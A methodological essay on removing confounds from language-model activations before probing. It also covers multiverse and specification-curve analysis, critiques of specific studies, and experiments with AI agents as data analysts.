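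Wider removal also reduced search performance outside the original collections. When transformations fitted on one collection were applied to five unfamiliar legal search tasks, the autoencoder method lowered the search score by 0.007 to 0.020, and removing a comparable amount of variation by principal components did similar damage. The study did not examine how correlation between the confound and the meaning of a text affects removal. That correlation makes the methods disagree in the worked example.

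## Removal that leaves the confound in, or takes the finding out

Removal was easy in the worked example because the confound shifted the activations in a straight line and the researcher knew its value for every text. When either condition fails, removal may leave some of the confound's effect in the result. Removal can also take out part of what the claim is about, and some methods create patterns that were not in the data.

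### Incomplete removal

Linear erasure makes the average activation the same for every value of the confound, but other differences can remain. Suppose one activation number is always 0 for short texts and either −3 or +3, equally often, for long ones. The average is 0 in both groups, so LEACE has nothing to remove and no linear probe can beat a constant guess, but squaring the number still reveals which texts are long. A small neural network could still identify gender in Ravfogel and colleagues' word vectors after erasure, so some nonlinear traces must have remained there too.

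Whether this trace of length matters depends on what uses the activations next. If the activations reflect difficulty only through length, a linear probe for difficulty can't use the trace, because erasure also gives hard and easy texts the same average activation. The model's later layers are nonlinear, so they may be able to use it. Linear erasure can therefore be enough to support a claim about what a linear probe detects, but not a claim about how the model behaves after erasure.

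Errors in measuring the confound are a problem even for linear probes. Length is easy to count, but labels for topic, tone or valence usually come from human raters or another model, and some of them will be wrong. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the consequences with ice-cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise on hot days. In one simulated set of 120 days, their correlation was 0.49, which fell to −0.02 after controlling for the recorded temperature. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced the correlation only to 0.33. The ratings had a reliability of 0.40, meaning that actual temperature accounted for 40% of their variance. Controlling for the ratings left a spurious association in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

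They also calculated how often a researcher would wrongly conclude that a predictor adds something beyond the confound. The nominal rate of such errors is 5%.

| Sample size | Correlation of the confound with predictor and outcome | Error rate at reliability 0.4 | Error rate at reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
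| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The error rate is highest in the largest samples, even though the correlations there are the weakest. A larger sample makes the leftover association easier to detect without correcting the ratings. This is a concern for probing studies, in which researchers can often generate thousands of texts easily.

The same thing happens in the worked example if the labels for c are wrong in a random 10% of texts. Among texts labelled long, 97% of the hard ones really are long, but only 69% of the easy ones are. A researcher who matches on the labels therefore still compares longer hard texts with shorter easy ones. The difference of means for z is (2, 1.12), so nearly half of the original 2.4 from the confound remains. Its cosine with the true direction is 0.87, instead of the 1 that perfect labels would give. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which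 estimate the error in each measure together with the relations among the underlying variables.

### Excess removal

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied the risk that removing a concept damages features that merely correlate with it. They examined iterative nullspace projection and adversarial training, the main methods at the time, both of which use a probe to locate the concept. They prove that the probe can give weight to features for the model's main task even under ideal conditions, where those features and the concept features occupy separate coordinates and the concept features alone are enough to classify every text correctly.

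The reason lies in the margin, the distance from a classifier's boundary to the nearest example. On data that a linear classifier can separate, standard training moves towards the classifier with the largest margin. Suppose each text has a task coordinate m and a concept coordinate p, and the dataset consists of four points (m, p):

(1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 3), (1, −3)

The sign of p identifies the concept perfectly, and a probe that uses only p has a margin of 1. A probe that weights m and p equally also makes no mistakes, and its margin is larger, at 1.41, because m and p agree at the two points nearest the boundary.

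Projecting out this probe's direction moves (1, 1) to (0, 0) and (1, −3) to (2, −2). Both texts started with m = 1, but their task coordinates are now 0 and 2 because their concept coordinates differed. A task classifier that uses only m ignored the concept before the projection but is now affected by it. A second round of projection removes everything that is left.

To see whether this happens in practice, Kumar and colleagues used three collections of real text and one synthetic one.

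| Dataset | Main task | Concept to remove |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does a tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is a tweet positive or negative? | Author's race |
| Synthetic-Text | Does a sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length |

For each dataset, they first trained a task classifier only on texts with a single value of the concept, so that it could not learn to rely on the concept. They then froze the classifier and applied nullspace projection to its inputs. Successful removal should not change this classifier's predictions. On the synthetic data, its accuracy eventually fell to chance, 50%, and it fell faster the more closely the task and concept labels correlated. On MultiNLI, accuracy also fell to chance unless the labels were uncorrelated, and on the two Twitter datasets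 it dropped below 60%.

Stopping early did not solve the problem. In a version of the synthetic data where the two labels agreed in 80% of texts, the researchers tested the classifier at the round where its accuracy began to drop. Changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%, more than before any removal, so the projections had made the classifier depend more on the concept they were supposed to remove.

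Adversarial training failed differently. It reduced the classifier's reliance on negation words on MultiNLI but did not eliminate it, and it brought no significant reduction on the other datasets. The accuracy of a probe for negation words fell only to about the rate at which the task label and the negation label agreed. Perfect removal would leave the same accuracy, because the task label alone predicts the concept that well. So when a property and a confound correlate, above-chance probe accuracy on the confound does not prove that removal was incomplete.

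Newer methods avoid part of this problem. LEACE removes only one direction for a binary confound, so it cannot keep deleting directions until nothing remains. But LEACE and residualising can still damage a property correlated with the confound, as both did in the worked example. Kumar and colleagues' check is still useful for any of these methods. It starts with a classifier known not to use the confound, applies the removal, and tests whether the classifier starts to use it.

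### Artefacts that removal creates

Neuroscientists have dealt with similar problems in decoding, which means training a classifier to predict something about people, or what they are seeing or doing, from brain images. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted gender from the brain scans of 217 people. Men have larger brains on average, and the researchers wanted to know whether the scans contained other differences. Brain size correlated with gender at 0.59 when measured from grey matter and 0.65 when measured from white matter. Brain size alone predicted gender with a score of about 0.8 on a measure where chance is 0.5.

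#### Counterbalancing

The researchers first counterbalanced the data by discarding people until gender and brain size no longer correlated significantly, which left 117 people for the grey-matter analysis and 131 for the white-matter analysis. Accuracy rose in many of the analyses, although removing a strong confound and shrinking the sample so much should have lowered it. To find out why, they simulated 1,000 datasets and examined the one with the largest increase, where accuracy went from 0.589 to 0.801. In that dataset, a classifier got 75% of the discarded cases wrong, compared with 20% of those retained. They concluded that counterbalancing inflates accuracy by removing cases that are hard to classify.

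This evidence also fits another explanation, which is that a confound can mask a real signal. The cases it masks most are hard to classify, and balancing the data is likely to remove them. Snoek and colleagues built their main simulated features as weighted sums of the target and the confound, which had a correlation of 0.65. In that setup, a feature that predicts the target but shares little of that predictive power with the confound must have weights of opposite sign, so the confound masks the target. Counterbalancing beat the uncorrected analysis only when this shared predictive power was small. The higher accuracy may therefore be correct for a population in which gender and brain size are unrelated, but too high for people in general. Similarly, the score of a probe trained and tested on matched texts applies to matched texts, not to the original collection.

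#### Regression on the whole dataset

The second method was to regress brain size out of every image feature, using all 217 people, before splitting the data for cross-validation. Cross-validation divides the data into parts, called folds, and tests a classifier on each fold after training it on the others. Accuracy fell significantly below chance in every white-matter analysis and some grey-matter ones. A classifier with no useful information should score at chance, so something in the procedure was making it systematically wrong.

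The cause is easiest to see when the confound is identical to the label. Regression then gives both classes the same average on every feature over the whole dataset. Suppose that, by chance, one class averages 0.1 higher on some feature in the 80% of cases used for training. That class must then average 0.4 lower in the remaining 20%, and a classifier that has learned the training pattern will get the held-out cases wrong. Over many features these reversals add up. In simulated data with 1,000 features, no signal and a confound identical to the label, accuracy fell to 0%.

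The solution is to fit the regression on the training folds only and apply the same coefficients to the held-out fold. With this change, Snoek and colleagues found chance accuracy on simulated null data, and accuracy above chance but below the uncorrected level on real scans. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* also compared the two procedures for predicting sex from resting brain activity. Both lowered accuracy, and fitting within folds gave a better estimate of the classifier's accuracy on new data.

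#### Confound leakage

*Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) reports that regressing out a confound can add information about it to the features, even when the regression is fitted within folds. In an extreme test, the label itself served as the confound, so successful removal should have made prediction harder. Instead, across ten standard datasets, performance rose on eight for decision trees, on seven each for random forests (which combine many trees) and small neural networks, and on five for a nonlinear support vector machine. Linear models showed no such increase.

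In data about bank customers, a small decision tree's AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.98 after the removal, even though the features had barely changed. The researchers then shuffled each feature before removal, which destroyed any relation to the label. The tree scored 0.48 on the shuffled features but 0.99 after the researchers regressed out the label, so the removal itself must have supplied the information.

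Confound removal can leave the confound in the data when feature values are rounded. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1 and averages 0.40 in one group and 0.41 in the other. Regressing out group membership subtracts each group's average. The values become −0.40 and 0.60 in the first group, and −0.41 and 0.59 in the second, so the second decimal place identifies the group. A decision tree can use these tiny differences because it splits data at thresholds, whereas a linear model gains little from them. Skewed features can also reveal the group, because subtracting the averages may move one group's values into a gap in the other's.

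Hamdan and colleagues predicted attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from 6,016 features of the speech of 126 people. After they regressed out age, sex, education and depression score, a random forest's AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Regressing out only depression score gave an AUC of 0.91, and still gave 0.84 when they shuffled the features first. Depression score had a correlation of 0.61 with the diagnosis, and the removal had apparently passed it to the classifier. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* also reports slightly better predictions after removing sex, age and education, and attributes this to leakage. A small gain alone is weak evidence of leakage, since it could also come from removing a confound that masked the signal.

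A fixed eraser such as LEACE cannot leak in this way, because it never receives the confound's value for the texts it transforms. Judging by Hamdan and colleagues' evidence, residualising activations and then training a linear probe is also fairly safe. The risk of leakage is greater with nonlinear probes, especially on sparse autoencoder features. Most of these features are zero for most texts, and residualising turns the zeros into a different constant for each value of the confound.

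Shuffling the features before removal is a useful test, but it can miss leakage. In one of Hamdan and colleagues' simulations, leakage depended on how the feature and the confound varied together, and ordinary shuffling destroyed that relation too. In *The same analysis approach*, Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2018) recommend the broader check of running the complete analysis on control and simulated data as well as the real data. If a pipeline finds an effect in data that contain none, or misses one the researcher added, its result on the real data is hard to trust.

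### A probe for reasoning type

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, asked whether a language model represents deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning differently. They gave Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, 250 questions from each of three benchmarks:

- LogiQA 2.0, with logic questions, stood for deduction.
- ARC-Challenge, with science questions, stood for induction.
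- αNLI, which asks for the better explanation of two observations, stood for abduction.

At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt identified the reasoning type with 100% accuracy.

The benchmarks also differ in vocabulary, subject and layout, so the researchers tried to remove format. They used ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, to predict the activations from each question's benchmark and number of answer options, and from the length of the model's response. They then trained a new probe on the remainder. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they concluded that the original separation was "entirely driven by format confounds".

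The regression cannot support that conclusion, because the researchers assigned the labels by benchmark. Every LogiQA question counts as deductive and no other question does, so benchmark and reasoning type are the same variable under two names. Regressing out the benchmark amounts to

h̃ = h − (average h for questions from the same benchmark)

This gives all three reasoning types an average of zero, and by the LEACE theorem a linear probe then cannot learn to tell them apart. The penalty makes the averages only nearly equal, but that hardly matters. The result would be the same whatever had separated the benchmarks.

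| What separates the benchmarks in the activations | Probe before removal | Probe after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 100% | About chance |
| Reasoning type only | 100% | About chance |
| Both | 100% | About chance |

The check that Görgen and colleagues propose would have exposed the problem, because the same regression would reduce the probe to chance even on simulated activations that contained reasoning type and no format. Sahoo and colleagues do not say whether they fitted the regression within folds. A single exact regression on all the data should push accuracy below chance, as it did with the brain scans, but neither way of fitting it could separate format from reasoning type.

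They acknowledge in their limitations that regressing out the benchmark may remove genuine signal, and suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length instead. This would help less than it seems. Only αNLI has two options, so removing option count still removes the average difference between abduction and the other types. LogiQA and ARC might remain distinguishable, but the probe could again be detecting either their format or their type of reasoning. Response length is also a poor control because the researchers read the activations before the model writes its response, so length is a consequence of those activations.

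One of the supporting figures also looks wrong. Sahoo and colleagues report that a classifier given only the number of options identified the reasoning type 33.3% of the time. A two-option question is always abductive, so the classifier can get all of those right. For four-option questions, it can always answer "deductive" and be right half the time. That makes 500 correct answers out of 750, or 66.7%. A classifier that ignored option count would score 33.3%, yet they cite that score as evidence that option count is easy to exploit.

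Their best argument for format is that the probe matched every label. ARC questions probably involve a mixture of reasoning types, so the labels are only roughly right, and a probe that detected the actual reasoning should disagree with some of them. The perfect match is good reason to think the probe relies on the benchmark, although the activations could also represent reasoning type.

The paper also offers two kinds of evidence that do not depend on the regression. For the first, the researchers wrote a description of each reasoning type and used last-layer activations to measure its similarity to the model's written reasoning. The closest description matched the intended type in 42.5% of cases, against 33.3% by chance. They take this as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks. But they had said in advance that agreement significantly above chance would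 show the model adapting its strategy, and they report no significance test. If the roughly 750 responses are independent, 42.5% is about five standard errors above chance. The excess could arise because a science answer, for example, resembles one description in subject matter rather than in reasoning. The low overall agreement could mean that the descriptions do not distinguish reasoning types well. The measure therefore gives little support to either interpretation.

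The second is a steering test. The researchers had the model retry up to 15 questions it had answered wrongly while they added the difference between two reasoning types' average activations. The model then got 40.0% right, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same size. Five of the random directions did at least as well, which gives p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. With 20 random directions the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so the chosen direction could have reached significance only by outperforming all of them. On so few questions, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The direction also mixes reasoning type with everything else that distinguishes two benchmarks, so its failure is little evidence about whether a purer direction for reasoning type would work. The comparison with random directions is still useful, because without it the 40.0%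 might have looked like an effect of reasoning type.

Better evidence would require a set of questions in which each type of reasoning appears in each format. Researchers could, for example, write deductive questions in the two-option style of αNLI and abductive ones in the style of LogiQA, then test a probe trained on the original benchmarks. If the probe labelled a deductive question in αNLI style "abductive", it would be relying on the format. A "deductive" label would mean it was relying on the reasoning or on something else that had survived the rewriting. In a balanced set of such questions, format and reasoning type would not correlate, so regressing out format would leave the average differences between reasoning types intact. If the probe's accuracy then fell to chance, that would count against a linear representation of reasoning type. Sahoo and colleagues call for benchmarks with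 a common format, and for probes of the different kinds of question within LogiQA. Probing within LogiQA would be easier, but it would test distinctions within one benchmark rather than the three-way claim.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* provides this kind of overlap with a two-by-two design. Its probes overwhelmingly followed the format and did not generalise to free-form prompts. The control was only partial, but a probe that detected evaluation could have passed this test, whereas any probe for reasoning type would have failed after a regression on its own labels.

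## Which removal choices are defensible

A researcher testing whether a finding survives a change of removal method has to decide which methods to try. A method has no bearing on the finding if it leaves the confound in, or if it would give a null result regardless of what the model contained. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers in many disciplines, calls an analysis defensible if researchers could justify it to peer reviewers as the only analysis in a paper. They may justify it by theory, convention, statistical logic or an empirical check, though these are not equally strong.

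The standard for a defensible choice applies to a whole specification, meaning one complete set of analysis choices, because choices that are sound separately can fail together. For example, residualising is fairly safe when followed by a linear probe, but it can leak the confound into the features when followed by a decision tree.

### Tests of defensibility

**The method targets the stated estimand.** SPLICE leaves no linear trace of the confound, but in the worked example the direction found after applying it was no closer to the true one than before. It is therefore defensible for fair prediction but not for a claim about a direction. A researcher can apply this test only to a precise claim. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman point out in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that when the research question is vague, the estimand becomes one more choice open to the researcher.

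**The method respects the variable's causal role.** This role is sometimes unknown. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) describes an imaginary study of whether inflammation directly causes depression. Controlling for fatigue creates bias if fatigue is an effect of both, but is necessary for estimating the direct effect if fatigue is a step between them. The two causal diagrams predict the same relations among the measured variables, so the data cannot be used to choose between them. A similar problem arises with the length of a maths problem, which may be a common cause or a mediator. In such cases, whether a method meets this criterion depends on which diagram is assumed.

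**The data have overlap.** Overlap can exist but be too thin to use. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had AI agents reanalyse ten published studies from a management journal. In one study, the published weighting scheme gave a single observation nearly all of the control group's weight. The worked example has a milder version of this problem at a correlation of 0.95. Only 25 of its 1,000 texts break the pattern that hard texts are long and easy texts are short. Reweighting gives those 25 half of the total weight, so a few wrong labels among them could change the result.

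**A removal choice is easier to defend when a check shows that the confound is gone and the concept remains.** Whether the confound appears to be gone depends on the probe, since a nonlinear probe may find a confound that a linear one misses. Checking that the concept remains is harder, because the obvious evidence is the finding itself. A researcher who picked whichever method gave the strongest finding would favour methods that leave the confound in. For a similar reason, Short and colleagues warn against ranking analyses by effect size, which measurement bias can inflate. A fair check uses evidence other than the finding. Kumar and colleagues used a classifier that they knew did not depend on the concept being removed. Del Giudice and Gangestad judge a doubtful blood marker for inflammation by its correlations with other markers rather than its correlation with depression.

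**The method recovers a planted answer.** In the study of reasoning types, regressing out the benchmark would have failed this test by erasing the planted answer. Gao and Xiao found the opposite failure, an effect where none was planted, in a study that randomly assigned its treatment. Their agents repeatedly redrew the assignment with no effect built in. The published analysis should have given zero on average, but it gave about four-fifths of the effect the study had reported. Passing a simulation is weaker evidence than failing one, because the simulation may share the method's assumptions. For example, subtracting a straight line works well on simulated activations that change linearly with length, but real activations may follow a curve.

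Fixing the method before seeing results protects against choosing it for its result, but a researcher can also commit in advance to a bad method. A late change can also be correct. In another of the ten studies, the agents compared the effect of a policy with the "effects" at placebo dates. A code review found that many of these dates were too close to the real one, and moving them further away lowered one p-value for the full set of specifications from 0.09 to 0.035. The reason for the change was sound, but it also made the result significant at the usual 5% level, so readers need both p-values, which Gao and Xiao report.

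**The method has published precedent.** Precedent is the easiest test to pass and the least informative. Iterative nullspace projection was already one of the main removal methods when Kumar and colleagues proved that it can damage features it should leave alone. In three of the ten studies Gao and Xiao examined, the agent that rated each option judged the choice behind the paper's main result invalid, although all three papers had passed peer review. One of them calculated its standard errors as if treatment varied within regions, but whole regions received it together. Correcting this raised the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.150, and a model from another company reached the same overall verdict on the study.

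An invalid method can come to look standard if it often produces positive results, because journals prefer to publish those. Short and colleagues list this publication bias among the weaknesses of relying on precedent, and add that a method suited to one dataset may not suit another. Later studies may also copy their method from earlier ones. Hollowell removed 50% of neutral-text variance to replicate earlier work, so Hollowell's study gives no independent reason to choose 50%.

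Precedent is still useful for finding out what researchers might have done. In 2016, Steegen and colleagues introduced multiverse analysis, which runs and reports every specification in a declared set of defensible ones. They wanted to show how a published study could have turned out differently, so, as Rohrer and colleagues recount, they took their options from the original authors' other papers. Researchers who study circuits have similarly taken options from published code. A popular but invalid method belongs in a study of why published findings conflict, but not in the set used to judge whether a finding is correct.

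### Equivalent, non-equivalent and uncertain alternatives

Two defensible methods may still measure different things. Psychologists often score a detection task by the proportion of correct answers, or by an index called d′ that corrects for a tendency to answer "yes". Both are standard, but Short and colleagues note that the proportion of correct answers measures overall accuracy, while d′ measures sensitivity.

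Del Giudice and Gangestad describe three ways in which a researcher can expect alternatives to differ before seeing any results. One may measure the concept better than the other (measurement non-equivalence). They may estimate different effects (effect non-equivalence). Or they may estimate the same effect with different precision, for instance because one discards more data (power or precision non-equivalence). This leads to three types of decision:

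- **Type E (equivalent).** There is good reason to expect no difference that matters, so the choice is arbitrary and both options belong in the same multiverse.
- **Type N (non-equivalent).** There is good reason to prefer one option for the effect in question. The researcher should drop the other, or analyse it separately if it answers another interesting question.
- **Type U (uncertain).** The researcher cannot tell whether the options are equivalent, or knows that they differ but not which is better. The results then belong in separate, openly exploratory analyses.

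Some methodologists object that different procedures are never strictly equivalent, or that equivalence is a matter of degree. Del Giudice and Gangestad require only that the difference be too small to affect the conclusion, and suggest using simulation to find out how small that is. Whether two methods of removing a confound count as equivalent also depends on the claim being tested.

#### LEACE and mean projection

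These two methods are Type E for the accuracy of a linear probe retrained without regularisation. They are guaranteed to agree, so counting their agreement as two pieces of evidence would be a mistake.

For a claim about a direction, the choice is Type U. Both methods came close to the true direction in the worked example, but this depended on the noise. If the noise in h₂, the number that carries the confound, has a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1, the results are

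mean projection: (1.17, −0.35), cosine 0.96
LEACE: (0.54, −2.47), cosine 0.21

When h₂ is noisy, LEACE estimates the confound more from h₁, which carries the property, and so subtracts far too much. Extra noise in h₁ has the opposite effect and makes LEACE the better of the two methods. A researcher can tell which case applies, without looking at the finding, by planting a known direction in simulated activations with the same covariance as the real ones.

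#### Matching and residualising

Matching and residualising on length alone are non-equivalent (Type N) choices for a claim about how strongly a model separates hard texts from easy ones, because residualising also removes the part of difficulty that correlates with length.

Matching can also be more precise than residualising, even though it keeps fewer texts. With 200 texts and a correlation of 0.95, matching keeps only about 10 texts, but the expected difference between the classes is 3.2 standard errors. Residualising keeps all 200, and the expected difference is only 1.3 standard errors. A researcher who matches will probably detect difficulty, while one who residualises will probably miss it, although the activations contain it in both cases.

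Residualising by regressing on difficulty and length together estimates the same quantity as matching if the effect of length is linear and is the same for hard and easy texts. If nobody knows whether those conditions hold, the choice between the two methods is Type U.

#### Removing 50% or 90% of neutral-text variance

The choice between removing the components that explain 50% of the variance in neutral text and removing those that explain 90% is Type U for nearly any claim about a direction, because the additional components may contain the confound, the concept or neither. The higher threshold also removes much more of the space. Suppose that activations have 1,000 dimensions, and that 10 components explain 50% of the variance while 500 explain 90%. A direction unrelated to these components would lose about 1% of its squared length at the 50% threshold and about half at the 90% threshold.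 If a finding fades at 90%, the researcher can test whether removing 500 random directions weakens it by a similar amount. If it does, that would suggest the finding faded because so many dimensions were removed, regardless of what they contained.

| Options | Claim | Type |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE or mean projection | Accuracy of a retrained, unregularised linear probe | E |
| LEACE or mean projection | Direction of the property | U |
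| Matching or residualising on length alone | Size of the separation | N |
| Matching or regressing on length and difficulty together | Size of the separation | E if length acts linearly and equally in both classes, otherwise U |
| 50% or 90% of neutral-text variance | Direction of the property | U |

### Does one failure undermine a finding?

The case for treating a finding as unsupported when it fails in some defensible specifications runs as follows:

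1. The finding rests on the result of one specification.
2. Another specification is also defensible and gives a different result.
3. Nothing the researcher knew beforehand made the first specification better than the second.
4. Without such a reason, the researcher cannot accept the first result and dismiss the second.
5. The data therefore do not support the finding.

The third premise does not follow from the second. Two specifications can both be defensible even when one is better, so the argument works only for Type E choices. "A different result" is also ambiguous. If residualising 200 texts fails to detect difficulty, that is weak evidence against a matched analysis that detects it, because residualising would probably have missed difficulty even if it were there. Even a sound argument of this form shows only that the finding lacks support, and the finding could still be true.

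#### One good analysis may outweigh many poor ones

Del Giudice and Gangestad dispute the third premise. If an analysis involves five choices with two options each, and one option is better every time, only one of the 32 possible specifications uses the better option throughout. With three options each, only one in 243 uses the best option throughout. An average over all the specifications therefore mostly reflects poor analyses.

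Defenders of multiverse analysis largely accept this. Steegen and colleagues wrote that selective reporting would not be a problem if researchers based their analysis on sound and justifiable choices. They objected that the choice among alternatives is often arbitrary and that researchers rarely justify it. Simonsohn and colleagues, who developed the specification curve, a plot of all the results, likewise leave out any specification that is "unambiguously inferior". So a researcher with a good reason to prefer matching can state it and leave out residualising. But a researcher could use this freedom to exclude methods that give inconvenient results, which is why Del Giudice and Gangestad require evidence or theory for every exclusion.

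#### Different results may answer different questions

In one project, 29 teams analysed the same data on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Auspurg and Brüderl later reanalysed the project and, according to Rohrer and colleagues, found that the spread of results shrinks greatly when one keeps only the analyses that plausibly target the same estimand. Simonsohn and colleagues similarly argue that analyses with and without a given set of control variables answer different questions and do not usually belong in the same robustness test.

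This objection is strong for confound removal, because changing the method often changes the estimand. Short and colleagues report a practical remedy, which is to run a separate multiverse for each estimand. Separate multiverses will not remove all disagreement. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave AI analysts a dataset, a hypothesis and a fixed estimand, and used another AI to discard faulty analyses. On a question about television news and political views, the analyses that passed still gave estimates ranging from negative to positive. The analysts chose different control variables, regression methods and ways of pooling survey years. Some were told to look for support for the hypothesis, so the full range is probably wider than neutral analysts would produce.

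#### A large grid can mislead in both directions

Del Giudice and Gangestad simulated their inflammation study with 300 people and a true direct effect of 0.20. They combined 19 ways of measuring inflammation with 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers, for 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01, and only 27% of the estimates were significant, some of them in the wrong direction. Much of the error came from specifications that controlled for fatigue, which in this simulation was an effect of both inflammation and depression. A grid for difficulty probes that included output length as an optional control could produce the same error. After considering each choice on its merits, Del Giudice and Gangestad kept two separate sets of six specifications, one for each causal role fatigue might play.

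A grid of specifications can also make a false effect look robust. In the study where one observation had nearly all the control weight, 91 of 192 specifications supported the published conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also found an "effect" before the treatment happened.

Simonsohn and colleagues offer a test of whether the results as a whole, for example their median, are more extreme than expected if every specification had a true effect of zero. A test on the median would have helped little in the inflammation simulation, because the median was almost exactly zero. Short and colleagues point out that the share of specifications that give a result is not the probability that the result is true, partly because specifications that share many choices tend to agree. They recommend treating each result as possible and finding out which choices produce it.

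Given these replies, the effect of a failure depends on the type of choice. If a finding fails under a Type E alternative of similar precision, the researcher no longer has grounds to claim it. If the alternative answers a different question, the failure limits how broadly they can state the claim. If the finding fails under a Type U alternative, the claim becomes conditional, such as "the model encodes difficulty, provided that length is a mediator".

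### Who draws up the set

Two careful teams can still settle on different sets of defensible choices. Orben and Przybylski ran a specification curve on three datasets about teenagers' wellbeing and use of digital technology, and concluded that any association is small. Twenge and colleagues disputed some of their choices and ran their own curve on the same datasets. They reported a substantial negative association between social media use and wellbeing among girls. Rohrer and colleagues give this as an example of how a multiverse can fail to persuade, and suggest that every researcher may end up with a different multiverse.

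AI agents have made it easy to generate specifications, but they can be biased too. Bertran and colleagues varied the framing of the task across almost 5,000 runs, from calling the hypothesis implausible to encouraging the agent to hunt for a significant result. The share of accepted analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the encouraging framing than under the sceptical one, depending on the dataset. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that assigning agents different personas was enough to make them draw different and often opposing conclusions from the same data. On an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had analysed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between the estimates of teams with different ideologies.

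Gao and Xiao first had 150 agents, all versions of Claude, analyse the same stock-market data. Of the agents running one model, 87% chose the same statistic to measure market efficiency, while every agent running the other model chose a different one. None of the 150 used a method that 58% of human teams had used on similar questions, though the wording of the instructions may have discouraged it. Written reviews from other AI agents hardly changed the spread of results. Showing the agents five highly rated reports narrowed it sharply within some groups, but mostly because the agents copied the reports.

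For the ten published studies, they therefore divided the work among several agents. One agent listed every option it could find in a study's data and code. A different agent rated each option before any estimation began and decided how to test for significance. It rated 952 of the 1,857 options valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. Other agents ran the chosen combinations and checked the code, at a cost of $28 to $96 per study.

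A model from another company then repeated the whole procedure without seeing the first results. The two models agreed on 221 of the 334 options on both lists, and on the overall verdict for six of the ten studies. For one of the other four, the second model never proposed a control for existing trends that the first had included in every specification. The share of specifications supporting that study's published conclusion was 46% with the second model, compared with 10% with the first. Gao and Xiao recommend combining proposals from several models, which should make such omissions rarer.

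More proposals would not settle disagreements about which options are valid. In the study that assigned treatment at random, the first model chose a significance test based on redrawing the assignment, and none of 180 specifications passed. The second model preferred a different test, which 38% passed. Gao and Xiao leave these decisions to human experts. Their ten studies also come from a single management journal, so it is unclear how well agents would judge methods such as LEACE or neutral-text projection.

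## Measuring how far results spread across choices

Running every specification in a defensible set can leave a researcher with hundreds of results to summarise. The right measure of their spread depends on the form of the claim. A separation between two classes is a number, a concept direction is a vector, a circuit is a set of components, and a paper's conclusion is a sentence. In the worked example, matching and residualising gave separations that differed in size by more than a third but had exactly the same direction.

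### Numerical effects

The range from the lowest estimate to the highest is easy to understand, but one bad specification can determine it, and adding specifications can never narrow it. The median is less sensitive to extremes. The share of estimates with the same sign suits a claim that an effect is positive, although an estimate barely above zero counts the same as a large one.

Okubo (2026), in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, describes a summary that sociologists use, the robustness ratio:

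mean(b) / √(mean(SE²) + SD²)

Here b stands for the estimates from the different specifications, SE for their standard errors, and SD for the standard deviation of the estimates across specifications. By convention, a ratio of 2 or more counts as robust.

#### The specification curve

Unlike these summaries, the specification curve shows which choices led to which results. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) introduced it in *Specification Curve*. The researcher lists the reasonable options for each decision and runs every combination that is valid and not redundant. The upper panel of the plot shows the estimates in order of size, and the lower panel marks, under each estimate, the options that produced it. If the marks for one removal method all sit at the low end, that method tends to give small estimates.

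Simonsohn and colleagues' main example is a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. They identified five decisions, such as which storms to include and how to measure a name's femininity, which led to 1,728 specifications. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more. All but 24 of the estimates were positive, but only 37 were both positive and statistically significant.

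The share of positive estimates is misleading because all the specifications use the same storms. If a few deadly storms happen to have feminine names, most specifications will show a positive effect. Simonsohn and colleagues accounted for this with a joint permutation test. They shuffled the names among the storms, which removes any real link between names and deaths, and ran all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data. They did this 500 times and counted how often the shuffled results were at least as extreme as the real ones. They also applied the test to data from a field experiment in which employers received fictitious CVs, some with distinctively Black names.

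| Summary of the curve | Hurricanes | p | CVs | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median effect | 1.63 more deaths | 0.459 | 3.1 percentage points fewer calls | below 0.002 |
| Estimates with the predicted sign | 1,704 of 1,728 | 0.156 | 90 of 90 | 0.125 |
| Predicted sign and significant | 37 of 1,728 | 0.850 | 85 of 90 | below 0.002 |

The hurricane results are about what chance would produce. Of the 500 shuffled datasets, 425 had at least 37 significant specifications. For the CVs, unanimous agreement on the sign is weak evidence, because all 90 estimates also had the same sign in about a quarter of the shuffled datasets. (The p-value is half of that because the researchers counted exact ties as half.) The evidence for discrimination comes from the median and the number of significant results.

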